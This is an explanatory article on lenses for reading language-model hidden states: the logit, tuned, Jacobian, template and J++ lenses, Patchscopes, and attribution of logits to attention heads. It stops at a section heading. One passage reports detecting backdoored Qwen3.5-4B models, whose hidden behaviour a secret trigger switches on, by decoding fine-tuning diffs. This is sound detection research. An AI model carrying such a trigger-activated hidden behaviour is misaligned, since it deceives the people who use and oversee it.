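Once trained, a translator applies the same matrix and constant to every text, while the layers it replaces can adapt to the text. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) separates the resulting errors by source. The study looks for the attention heads that fetch an answer from a long document, and estimates each head's effect by multiplying what the head adds to the residual stream by the answer token's row of W_U. This applies the logit lens to a single head's output and ignores what later layers do with it.

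They argue that two of these omissions can be corrected in principle. The final normalisation rescales the state, and later attention heads amplify or cancel parts of it, but both effects are linear in the head's output, so a learned matrix can account for them. Later feed-forward sublayers, however, apply a non-linear function. If a head's output starts to point towards the answer only after a feed-forward sublayer has transformed it, no linear lens can detect its contribution.

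The claim about attention holds only when the attention weights are fixed. In a real model they depend on the text, so one matrix can at best capture attention's typical effect. A translator also receives the state at only one position. When GPT-2 had to repeat "plasma" from an earlier sentence, some head had to copy the word from another position. Below the layer where that happens, a translator can guess the word from the surrounding text but can't retrieve it from the earlier position.

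Normalisation can also cause errors. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael et al. (2026) removed sentences from prompts and measured the change in a model's log-odds (the difference between the logits of two answers). They split this change into a direct part, due to the change in the state itself, and a part due to the normalisation dividing the new state by a different number. In Llama and Qwen models, the part due to the divisor was 6.0% to 16.2% as large as the direct part, and it worked against the direct part in about half of the cases. A lens that gets the divisor wrong will therefore give the wrong confidence, by an amount that varies with the text. It will still rank the tokens correctly, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

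Gema and colleagues also tried the tuned lens on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, applying the translator A_l to each head's output before multiplying by W_U. Most of the high-scoring heads were still in layers 35 to 60, but two heads in layer 11 scored high only with the translator. To compare the rankings, they disabled the top-ranked heads and measured how much the model's answers still overlapped with the correct ones. Less overlap meant that the ranking had found more important heads. When they disabled many heads, a ranking based only on where heads direct their attention had beaten the plain W_U ranking. With 20 disabled, the overlap was 0.118 for the attention ranking and 0.369 for the W_U ranking. The translator closed much of this gap, but when they disabled only a few heads, the plain W_U ranking found the more important ones.

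Activation patching also captures non-linear effects, because the model's real later layers process the replaced state. On Qwen3-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, Gema and colleagues patched one head at a time and compared the ten most important heads with the ten picked by the plain W_U score. Only two matched in Qwen and three in Gemma. Non-linear processing may account for part of the mismatch. Other heads may also compensate when only one is patched, in which case patching underrates heads that matter as a group.

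## How does the Jacobian lens work?

The Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic published in July 2026, has one matrix per layer, like the tuned lens, but it doesn't need to be trained to match the model's output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues obtain each matrix by calculating how the final hidden states change when a hidden state at layer l changes slightly, and averaging the result over many texts. The lens is meant to list the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text, while the tuned lens is meant to predict the next token.

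### A derivative instead of training

The Jacobian matrix describes how small changes to the hidden state at layer l affect the final hidden state. If each state has d numbers, the matrix is d × d, and each entry is the rate at which one number in the final state changes as one number in the layer l state changes. Multiplying the matrix by a small change to the layer l state gives approximately the resulting change to the final state. This first-order approximation treats the later layers as if they were linear, and it becomes less accurate as the change grows.

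In the toy model whose last layer rotates (−0.5, 2) back to (2, 0.5), the Jacobian is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is also the matrix a translator would have to learn. This Jacobian is the same for every text because the toy layer only rotates. The later layers of a real model are not linear, so their Jacobian varies with the text and the position.

Attention also spreads the effect of a change at position t to later positions, and Gurnee and colleagues count these effects too. Their matrix for layer l is

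J_l = E[∂h_(L,t') / ∂h_(l,t)]

where E stands for the average over prompts, over positions t, and over all positions t' from t onwards. The readout is

p_l = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

and setting J_l to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

The derivative of a constant is zero, so if the later layers always add (1, 0), whatever the hidden state, that vector doesn't affect J_l. The lens has no term like the translator's b_l to restore it. This should make the Jacobian lens poor at predicting the next token, and Gurnee and colleagues found it worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. They don't consider this a defect, because they want to see concepts that the model uses on the way to its answer.

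Each row of W_U J_l is a direction in hidden-state space that corresponds to one token. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains why these directions are useful for steering. Averaging is linear, so the average of a token's score gradients is the gradient of its average score. A short move along a token's direction therefore raises that token's score, averaged over contexts, more than an equally long move in any other direction. The explanation leaves out the part of the final normalisation that rescales each state.

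### Computing the matrix

Gurnee and colleagues use 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles the model's training data. For each sequence, they run the model forward once, then run backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, once for each of the d numbers in the final hidden state. Each backward pass reaches every layer, so it fills in one row of every layer's matrix. The pass starts from the chosen number at all positions at once, which adds up the effects on all later positions. Earlier positions contribute nothing because a token can't affect what comes before it.

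Fitting the Jacobian lens to the largest GPT-2, whose hidden states have 1,600 numbers each, would take 1,600 backward passes per sequence and 1.6 million in total, although software can run many of them at once. After that, reading a hidden state takes one extra matrix multiplication. The fitting uses 128,000 tokens of text, about 1/500 of the amount used to train the tuned lens.

The published code differs slightly from the formula. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, it sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and skips the first 16 positions of each sequence, where hidden states have unusual statistics. If every pair of positions counts equally, the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor, which the final normalisation removes.

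Gurnee and colleagues tried several other versions on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- They stopped at the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. This became the default for that model.
- They held the attention weights fixed during the backward pass, so that the matrix reflects what the heads copy but not changes in where they look. This sometimes gave directions with a larger effect on the output.
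- They counted only the effect on the current position, or only the effect on later ones.
- They took the median instead of the mean, and excluded positions or prompts with outlying values.
- They varied the number of sequences from 1 to 1,000. Ten were enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding intermediate concepts, and more text brought modest gains.

The results were fairly similar across these versions, and selecting particular kinds of text or positions brought no meaningful improvement.

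### What averaging keeps and what it cancels

A Jacobian computed from a single prompt reflects both the general effect of a hidden state and effects specific to that prompt. Suppose two prompts have the Jacobians ((1, 2), (0, 1)) and ((1, −2), (0, 1)), written row by row. Their average is the identity matrix. The table shows the results of applying each of the three matrices to the hidden state (0.2, 1), using W_U from the earlier toy model and leaving out normalisation.

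| Matrix | Result | Logit of *Paris* | Logit of *London* | Logit of *the* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A: ((1, 2), (0, 1)) | (2.2, 1) | 4.4 | 2 | −3.2 |
| Prompt B: ((1, −2), (0, 1)) | (−1.8, 1) | −3.6 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Average: ((1, 0), (0, 1)) | (0.2, 1) | 0.4 | 2 | −1.2 |

The second number in the state raises *Paris* in prompt A and lowers it by the same amount in prompt B, so the effects cancel. It raises *London* equally in both prompts, so that effect remains after averaging. The averaged readout ranks *London* first, which is the word this state favours regardless of context.

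In prompt A, though, the state does push the model towards *Paris*, and the averaged lens misses this because the effect cancels out. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) instead computes a separate Jacobian for each input. It treats the normalisation, the attention weights and part of the feed-forward sublayer as constants, and the resulting matrix reproduces the model's output for that input almost exactly. But the matrix describes only that input, so it can't serve as a lens for other texts.

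In a real network, few effects are perfectly consistent or cancel perfectly. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the directions that dominate the average are those whose effect stays similar across positions and contexts, and along which a small change grows most through the layers or persists longest across tokens. Their dominance is not always strong, especially near the output, where the Jacobian approaches the identity.

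*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects a function's average derivative to the slope of its best linear fit. The two are equal when the input is normally distributed. For x³, both are 3 if x follows the standard normal distribution. If x is only ever 1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. Hidden states aren't normally distributed, so a lens made from derivatives and one fitted to outputs can differ considerably even when both have the same target. The same paper finds that most of the Jacobian's effect falls on a few positions a short distance ahead, so when the lens ranks a word highly because the model may say it later, "later" usually means soon.

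### Splitting a state into token directions and swapping them

The lens's ranked list is repetitive because related words have similar directions. To get a shorter list, Gurnee and colleagues write the hidden state as a sum of a few token directions, each with a positive weight, plus a remainder. Without a limit on the number of directions, this sum wouldn't be unique. In the toy model, with J_l equal to the identity, the state (2, 0.5) is 1 × *Paris* + 0.25 × *London*, but it is also 2 × *Paris* + 1.25 × *London* + 2 × *the*. This problem arises whenever the vocabulary is larger than d, so they allow at most about 25 directions and search for the combination closest to the hidden state. They call the set of all states that such combinations can produce the J-space.

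The figure of 25 comes from adding token directions to the reconstruction of a hidden state until the next one improves it less than a random direction would. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the median stopping point was about 25 directions. Together these directions accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states beyond what random directions explained, so most of what a state contains lies outside the J-space.

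The lens's top 25 tokens do not represent 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were among the top 25 at any given comma, even though Gurnee and colleagues counted a word if it appeared at any middle layer. At a single layer, only one or two appeared. When all 80 words came from one category, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few words, including words the model had not yet reached. In that case, the readout represents the category rather than a memory of the list.

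To test whether the model uses a token's direction, Gurnee and colleagues exchange it for another's. Let v_s be the direction of the original token, v_t that of its replacement, and V the matrix with these two as columns. They proceed as follows:

1. Compute c = V⁺h, the two amounts of v_s and v_t that together come closest to the hidden state h. V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and it avoids counting the overlap twice when the two directions aren't perpendicular.
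2. Exchange the two numbers in c to get σ(c).
3. Replace h with h + V(σ(c) − c).

For example, if h is (2, 0.5, 3) and the directions are (2, 0, 0) for *Paris* and (0, 2, 0) for *London*, then c is (1, 0.25). Swapping these two coefficients gives (0.25, 1), and the new state is (0.5, 2, 3). The third number stays the same because both directions are zero there.

Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed *Soccer* just before the answer, and when they swapped it with *Rugby*, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials, although it had not been in the top ten before.

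Changing the answer to a question about the swapped concept is harder. Replacing France with China led Claude to give Beijing, Chinese and Asia as the capital, language and continent. But *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, points out that over all the subjects tested, the answer matched the new concept in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials about countries and in none of the 48 about numbers. Gurnee and colleagues report that most failures occurred when the original token's direction was only weakly active, perhaps because the model represents the concept in a way that no single token matches.

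### The global workspace claim

The paper's title refers to a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to this theory, most brain processing happens in separate specialist systems, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a small shared workspace that all these systems can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space plays a similar role. The model can report what is in the J-space, change its contents when told to, reason with them and use them for many tasks, while much routine processing bypasses the J-space.

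In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for *Spanish* with the one for *French*. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still wrote Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The model evidently represents the language in more than one way, and the swap changes only the representation it uses to answer explicit questions.

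The link to verbal report is partly built in, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. The other properties don't follow from the definition, so they are stronger evidence. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that a transformer has the brain's full architecture. They note that it has no clearly separate specialist systems and no feedback loops within a single run. They distinguish access to information from subjective experience and take no position on how the two are related.

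In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They see evidence of globally available information and early signs of self-monitoring, their two requirements for a conscious machine. This conclusion depends on their functional definition, in which being conscious of something just means having it in the workspace. They also list differences between Claude and people. People can usually hold three or four items in working memory, compared with 25 for Claude, although many of the lens's tokens may be facets of one thought. Claude also has no body, no lasting memory of events and almost no self-sustaining activity.

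### Words longer than one token

The lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it has no entry for a concept whose name takes several tokens. "Prompt injection" can only appear as two separate words, and "blackmail" shows up as the fragment "black". The readout also doesn't show how concepts are related, for example when it contains *spider*, *legs* and *eight*. Even above the unreadable first third of the network, the top tokens at some positions make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these readouts are noise from averaging, concepts without a one-token name, or meaningful content that people fail to recognise.

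Their template lens handles longer words by working from examples. They chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that lead up to each word and stop just before it. For each word w, they averaged the hidden states at the ends of its passages to get μ_w. The word's direction at a given layer is then

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ is the average over the other words, Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The subtraction removes whatever all the passages share. The inverse covariance reduces the influence of directions in which hidden states vary a great deal anyway. If hidden states were normally distributed, this formula would give approximately the average derivative that the Jacobian lens computes, by the same mathematics as in the x³ example.

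Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the template lens on 126 prompts, each involving an unstated intermediate concept one to four tokens long. The Jacobian lens found single-token concepts well but got sharply worse as the names grew longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Template directions can also be swapped to change a model's answer. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude answered "Russian", but after the template direction for Tchaikovsky was swapped for Beethoven's, it answered "German". Swapping the Jacobian lens's directions for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not produce this change.

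Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips to the final answer too early, and a few irrelevant words appear in many of its readouts. At the last layer, the lens's top ten words included the model's next word only 67% of the time. Someone also has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and each word requires a few hundred runs of the model. To read out free-form phrases, Gurnee and colleagues trained another model to propose phrases whose template directions add up to the hidden state. On a message about an acetaminophen overdose, this "oracle lens" produced the phrase "dosage be toxic" before Claude had replied. It takes much more compute than the template lens because it requires fine-tuning two additional models.

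### Replications and criticism

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens mainly on Anthropic's own models, but others have tested it on open-weight models. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, included an independent replication of some findings on one such model in his part of the invited commentary. Hugging Face's article applies the Jacobian lens and the logit lens to the 34-layer Gemma-3-4b, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" appeared under the Jacobian lens at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This is only one prompt, but the result matches the pattern in Claude.

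Other groups have adopted the lens for new purposes. *U-Space* (2026) uses it to read a model's uncertainty, always at two-thirds of the network's depth, and *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) extends it to Mamba models, which carry a running state from token to token instead of using attention. The lens doesn't work equally well on every model. Ni and Zou's results for Llama were inconclusive, and the beginner who tested the smallest GPT-2 described the attempt as a failed replication.

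*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) is the most detailed independent comparison. It tests Minerva-7B-Instruct, an Italian-English model with 32 layers, on 25 facts, presenting a falsehood about each in five ways. The model rarely accepted a falsehood when the prompt stated it openly and asked for the truth, but it accepted 18 of the 25 when the question presupposed them, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?"

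Minerva gave 29 wrong answers. Davide and Collovà checked whether the true answer was still among the top ten tokens at layers 19 to 29. It was there in 25 cases with the Jacobian lens and in 21 with the plain unembedding. In the four extra cases, the true answer ranked eighth or ninth under the Jacobian lens and between 17th and 21st under the unembedding, so counting the top 25 tokens instead would have removed the difference.

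They then erased the false token's direction from the hidden states and let the model answer again. This corrected 11 of the 25 answers and made three worse. Erasing a random direction, the direction of an unrelated token or that of the true token corrected none. As a check on the method, they erased the true token's direction on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, and the correct answer disappeared from 99 of its responses. In one of these, the model attributed the *Mona Lisa* to "an Italian artist named Italian painter".

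The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens as useful for interventions, a strength that the logit and tuned lenses largely lack. In Minerva, however, Davide and Collovà found that directions taken straight from W_U also restored correct answers, and they concluded that the Jacobian lens is mainly valuable for reading activations. They tested layers at 61% to 94% of the network's depth, where the Jacobian and logit lenses already agree fairly closely in Claude, so the experiment can't rule out a larger advantage for the Jacobian lens in earlier layers.

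Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens tries to improve the average Jacobian. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* explains that the method sorts a layer's hidden states into eight clusters and computes a separate average Jacobian for each. It then combines the eight matrices with weights chosen so that the lens finds the known intermediate step in practice questions. A cluster that gives incoherent readouts gets a small or even negative weight. The method also changes the backward pass to keep noise from building up through the normalisations and feed-forward sublayers. The result is still one matrix per layer, but fitting it requires labelled questions, unlike fitting the original lens.

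The same paper tested these lenses on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. The researchers took the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed each layer's weights and decoded them into words. In 10 of 12 settings, the Jacobian lens ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour higher than the logit lens did, by median rank across layers. The Jacobian lens rarely helped when they combined all layers, because it ranked the same unrelated tokens highly in many layers. The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 settings and the Jacobian lens in 11. It also placed a word naming the behaviour among the top ten in 11 settings.

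## Why are the early layers hard to read?

Every lens described so far works worst in the layers nearest the input, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 even the Jacobian lens shows mostly noise in the first third of the network. Early layers may not yet hold anything the model could put into words, because they are still processing the input. Or they may hold such content in a form the lenses can't decode. The difference matters to anyone using a lens to monitor a model, because in the second case the lens would miss content that is there.

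### Joining word pieces and recognising names

The residual stream at each position starts with the embedding of only one token. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, none of which means an amphitheatre. Before the model can use the word, attention has to bring information from the earlier tokens to the position of the last one. Researchers call this detokenisation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and notes that models also combine the separate tokens of names such as "Beats Music" in their early layers.

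*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines how twelve models start joining the pieces of a word when reading English. In the first layer, a few attention heads send a weak signal from the preceding token to the word's last piece. The feed-forward sublayer then combines this signal with the last piece's own embedding. Words of two to six tokens all follow this pattern, with the middle pieces relaying the signal. Most of the joining happens in the first 6% to 30% of the layers, and the exact depth depends on how the model encodes token positions, not on its size.

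According to *From Tokens to Words* (2024), the model forms a representation of the whole word at its last token in the early to middle layers, where the feed-forward sublayers match the word's tokens against a kind of internal dictionary. This dictionary includes words that aren't in the tokenizer's vocabulary, and a lens can't output those words even when the hidden state represents them clearly.

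*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes four stages of processing, starting with detokenisation, based on experiments that delete or swap whole layers. In the second stage, the model builds up features of each token from its context. It then converts these features into plausible next tokens, and finally removes features that only add noise to the prediction. During the second stage, the model makes little progress towards predicting the next token, but probes trained on its hidden states become much more accurate. If this hypothesis is right, a lens should show little during the first two stages, because it can only show words.

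Simple methods can still extract information from the early layers. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* fits a single direction in an early layer that predicts whether the model will succeed in joining a word's pieces. This direction scores 0.94 on words without context and 0.97 on natural text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A lens cannot display this information because it shows only tokens, and "the pieces of this word will join" is not a token.

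### Three bands of layers in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues looked for where Jacobian-lens readouts start to carry content, using 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5. One of their measures is excess kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens score far above the rest. It is computed by standardising the scores, averaging their fourth powers and subtracting 3. Scores that follow a bell curve, as random noise tends to, give zero. If 99 tokens score 0 and one scores 10, the result is about 95.

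They also checked how often the model's next token was among the lens's top tokens, and whether the top token stayed the same across nearby positions. They counted how many dimensions the lens's token directions span, and tested how strongly the next feed-forward sublayer amplifies these directions compared with random ones.

| Measure | Up to about 38% depth | About 38% to 92% | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
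| Accuracy on the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps steeply |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence of the top token across positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Share of dimensions that the token directions span | Small | Much larger | Rises again |
| Amplification by the next feed-forward sublayer | About 1× | Up to about 10× | Falls |

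Gurnee and colleagues call the three bands sensory, workspace and motor. In the workspace band, readouts contain abstract concepts that can persist over many tokens. In the motor band, the readouts turn into the next token. Comparing layers by how their token directions are arranged relative to one another gives the same three blocks. The percentages only approximate the boundaries, since the sampled layers are about four percentage points apart and some models change more gradually.

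All these measures depend on the Jacobian lens, so they would be near zero in the early layers whether the model had no content there or the lens failed to detect it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and looked for evidence that didn't depend on the lens.

### Mixing two countries

Their experiment feeds the model a word that is partly one country and partly another. In a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replace the embedding of the country's name with

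e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

where e_A and e_B are the embeddings of two countries and α goes from 0 to 1. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and recorded the hidden state at the mixed token's position in every layer they sampled.

For each layer, let h_A and h_B be the states that the two unmixed countries produce. The position of the mixed state h along the line between them is

s = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

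so s is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. This calculation uses neither W_U nor a lens.

In the early layers, s is roughly proportional to the mixture, so an input that is 30% country A gives a state about 30% of the way along the line. From about layer 38, s stays close to 0 or 1 and switches abruptly between them when α passes a threshold. Even at the most ambiguous mixtures, the states in the middle and late layers fall into two groups, one near each country.

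The change occurs at about the depth where the Jacobian lens starts to give useful readouts, which suggests that the 38% boundary reflects something in the model. But the experiment only shows where the model resolves an ambiguity, and an earlier layer could hold a clear concept when the input is clear. The Jacobian lens gives some evidence of this, because after the first few layers it ranks the country highly for unmixed inputs, well before layer 38. For ambiguous inputs, one of the two countries appears only at layer 38. The lens can therefore read some content in the early layers, although most of its readouts there are noise.

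### How the tuned lens predicts without reading

The tuned lens predicts the next token better than the logit lens at every depth, but in the first third of Sonnet 4.5 this advantage comes from a learned constant b_l, a vector that is the same for every text. The advantage is therefore weaker evidence against empty early layers than it seems. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two lenses' token directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in these layers, so the learned matrix A_l is close to the identity. When they removed b_l, the KL divergence between the two lenses' readouts fell to nearly zero.

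A constant can greatly improve predictions without carrying any information about the text. Suppose the toy model's final output gives *Paris* a probability of 0.95 and *London* 0.05 on one text, and the reverse on another. A readout that always gives each city 0.5 is about 0.49 nats from either output. That is much closer than the logit lens's reading of the rotated state in the earlier example, which was 4.57 nats away, but the constant readout can't distinguish the two texts.

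Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens makes no use of its input in these layers. The hidden state still enters the formula, but with a near-identity matrix it contributes only what the logit lens would read from it, which is noise at this depth. The finding also doesn't rule out a better matrix. Training starts every matrix at the identity, and a matrix may stay near there because moving away brings too little gain. The result may not hold for other models either, since the very confident early predictions that Belrose and colleagues saw in Pythia after "It was the best of times" must have depended on the text.

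*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that early layers rank common tokens highest, and interprets these tokens as the model's statistical guesses while it still lacks information about the context. But a readout can favour common tokens whatever the layer contains. If a readout gives the same prediction for every input, the prediction with the lowest average KL divergence is the average of the model's outputs, which favours common tokens. In the smallest GPT-2, the constants added in the last step of the computation also pushed the logit lens towards common tokens. Common tokens at the top of an early readout are therefore weak evidence that the layer itself encodes a guess.

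### Letting the model decode its own states

A linear lens can only read content that one matrix can convert into word scores. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, instead use the model itself as the decoder, by means of activation patching:

1. Run the model on the text of interest and save the hidden state at one layer and position.
2. Write a second prompt that invites the model to describe or repeat something, with a placeholder such as "x" where that thing should go.
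3. Run the model on the second prompt, and replace the placeholder's hidden state at a chosen layer with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run and read the text that the model generates.

The second prompt contains nothing from the original text, so whatever the model writes about that text has to come from the saved state.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried to recover the next token by patching a hidden state into a second prompt that repeats arbitrary tokens in pairs, which encourages the model to repeat the patched state as a token. They tested four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. From layer 10 upwards, this method matched the model's real prediction more often than the logit lens or a fitted affine map did. Every method did worse in the first 10 layers, where the repetition prompt was about as accurate as the logit lens and the affine map was slightly better.

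They then used a second prompt that lists a few names with short descriptions and ends with the placeholder. With this prompt, Vicuna 13B produced readable text from the hidden states of its first layers. The table shows the descriptions it wrote for the hidden state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales".

| Layer | What the generated text describes |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
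| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | The title of the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles |

At first the state represents only "Wales", and the following layers add the words before it. The researchers repeated the test on 200 popular and 200 obscure names and compared the generated descriptions with Wikipedia's. Similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, possibly because the original placeholder was still influencing the text. Descriptions of obscure names were much less accurate.

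Vicuna was also one of the four models in the next-token test. In its first 10 layers, the same basic technique recovers who or what a name refers to but does poorly at recovering the next word. This is good evidence that these states contain content that can be put into words, mostly about the input. The result also fits the timing of detokenisation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* explains that, in the experiments on joined words, researchers used Patchscopes to check whether a word's original tokens could be recovered from a single hidden state.

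Patchscopes can make a hidden state seem to contain more information than it does, because the layers that run after the patch can add knowledge. The state at layer 6 has to identify Diana, but the dates may come from later layers. This also complicates a comparison with linear probes on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched the state for a name into prompts such as "The largest city in x" and checked whether the answer appeared in the next 20 tokens. When the task was to name a company's chief executive, Patchscopes were right 48% of the time and probes 5%, averaged over layers. Patchscopes were significantly better on six of twelve tasks, and their advantage was most consistent in the early layers. However, Patchscopes were counted as correct if patching into any layer of the second run gave the answer, while each probe had one attempt. On half of the tasks,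 the probes also had fewer than 40 training examples.

### The distance to the output

If early states can describe a princess, the Jacobian lens may be missing some of their content. One possible reason is the number of layers between an early state and the output. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* models the effect of a small change as growing or shrinking by some factor at each layer. If the effect grows by 5% per layer along one direction and shrinks by 5% along another, the first ends up less than three times as large as the second after 10 layers, but about 400 times as large after 60. A few directions would then dominate the average Jacobian of an early layer, which fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the early token directions span only a small part of the space.

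Averaging over later positions may also hide early content, because it suppresses information that changes quickly from token to token, such as the type of word. Early layers are thought to compute this kind of local information. But the version of the lens that counts only effects on the current position worked about as well as the others for finding intermediate concepts, so averaging is probably not the whole problem.

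*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists noisy early readouts among the lens's limitations. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether this noise comes from the model or the lens. Early layers may do low-level parsing that never belongs in a workspace, or they may hold concepts that the model could verbalise, in a geometry that an average Jacobian to the distant final layer fails to capture. The block structure of the layers fits both explanations. The Patchscopes results show that some early content can be put into words, but they come from older, much smaller models and don't show that the original model would use that content to report or reason. Testing this would mean finding a concept that Patchscopes can decode from an early layer but the Jacobian lens can't, then changing it to see whether the model's answer changes.

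## What do weights, neurons and attention heads say when projected onto words?

The lenses described so far decode a whole hidden state. A hidden state is a sum, so W_U can instead multiply just one of its terms, such as the output of a single feed-forward sublayer or attention head. It can also multiply a vector of the right length taken from the model's weights, which doesn't depend on any text. Either way, the result is a score for every token, but it describes one component rather than everything the model has computed up to that point.

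### Dividing a logit among its parts

Direct logit attribution splits the model's logit for a token into contributions from individual components. Let u_y be the row of W_U for token y, and s the number by which the final normalisation divides the last hidden state. Then

logit(y) = u_y · h_L / s = (u_y · h_0 + u_y · a_1 + u_y · f_1 + … + u_y · f_L) / s

and each term, divided by s, is one component's contribution. The amounts by which RMSNorm afterwards multiplies each number are fixed, so they can go into u_y.

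In the toy model with *Paris*, *London* and *the*, the last hidden state (2, 0.5) is a sum of three terms. The earlier example left out normalisation. RMSNorm would divide this state by √((2² + 0.5²) / 2), or about 1.46.

| Component | Vector | *Paris* | *London* | *Paris* minus *London* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and layer 1 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.27 | 0.41 | −0.14 |
| Layer 2 | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
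| Layer 3 | (1.1, −0.3) | 1.51 | −0.41 | 1.92 |
| Total | (2, 0.5) | 2.74 | 0.69 | 2.06 |

The table holds the divisor at 1.46. If layer 3 actually added nothing, the state would be (0.9, 0.8), the divisor would shrink to 0.85, and the logit of *Paris* would be 2.11. Removing layer 3 would thus lower this logit by only 0.63, compared with 1.51 in the table. The gap between *Paris* and *London* would fall by 1.82, close to the table's 1.92. Changing the divisor scales all logits by the same factor, so it has little effect on a gap that is already small without layer 3. For this reason, comparing the logits of two tokens is often safer than looking at one.

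A state with two numbers exaggerates the problem, which was much smaller in Chlenski and colleagues' measurements on Llama and Qwen models.

### Finding the heads that fetch an answer

A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to, so the attribution can go one step further. Gema and colleagues use this to find the heads that retrieve an answer from a long document. The contribution that a head makes to answer token y from position j is

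φ_j = α_j u_y · (W_O v_j)

where α_j is the attention weight, v_j is the vector that the head computes from the state at position j, and W_O is the matrix that converts it back to the length of the residual stream.

They illustrate the formula with a document that mentions the Eiffel Tower and a question whose answer is "Yuki". One head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30, but the vector it adds is unrelated to "Yuki", so φ is about zero. Another head gives it a weight of only 0.08 but raises the logit of "Yuki" by 1.3. Ranking heads by attention weight would put the first head above the second.

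A head's score is its total contribution from the sentence that holds the answer, minus its contribution from an average stretch of the same length elsewhere. The subtraction cancels the contributions of heads that raise common tokens wherever they attend. Gema and colleagues then disabled the top-ranked heads by replacing their query vectors, which determine where a head attends, with an average. With 50 heads disabled, the overlap between Qwen3-8B's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.401 to zero. Disabling heads chosen by the strongest earlier method, which looks for heads that attend to the word being copied, reduced the overlap to 0.292, and disabling random heads left it at 0.358 or higher. Choosing heads with a variant of the new score that uses only the attention weights reduced it to 0.148.

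This test could be circular, because the method selects heads that raise the answer's logit and then shows that the answer suffers without them. Gema and colleagues therefore also disabled the lowest-ranked heads, whose contributions to the answer came mainly from the rest of the document, and this did about as little damage as disabling random heads. Without the top-ranked heads, the model could still do arithmetic and recall which country a city belongs to, but its accuracy on MuSiQue, a test that requires combining several passages, fell from 0.55 to 0.08. The results were less consistent in the Gemma and OLMo models, and in the largest Gemma the attention-only variant did more damage once many heads were disabled.

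### When later layers undo a contribution

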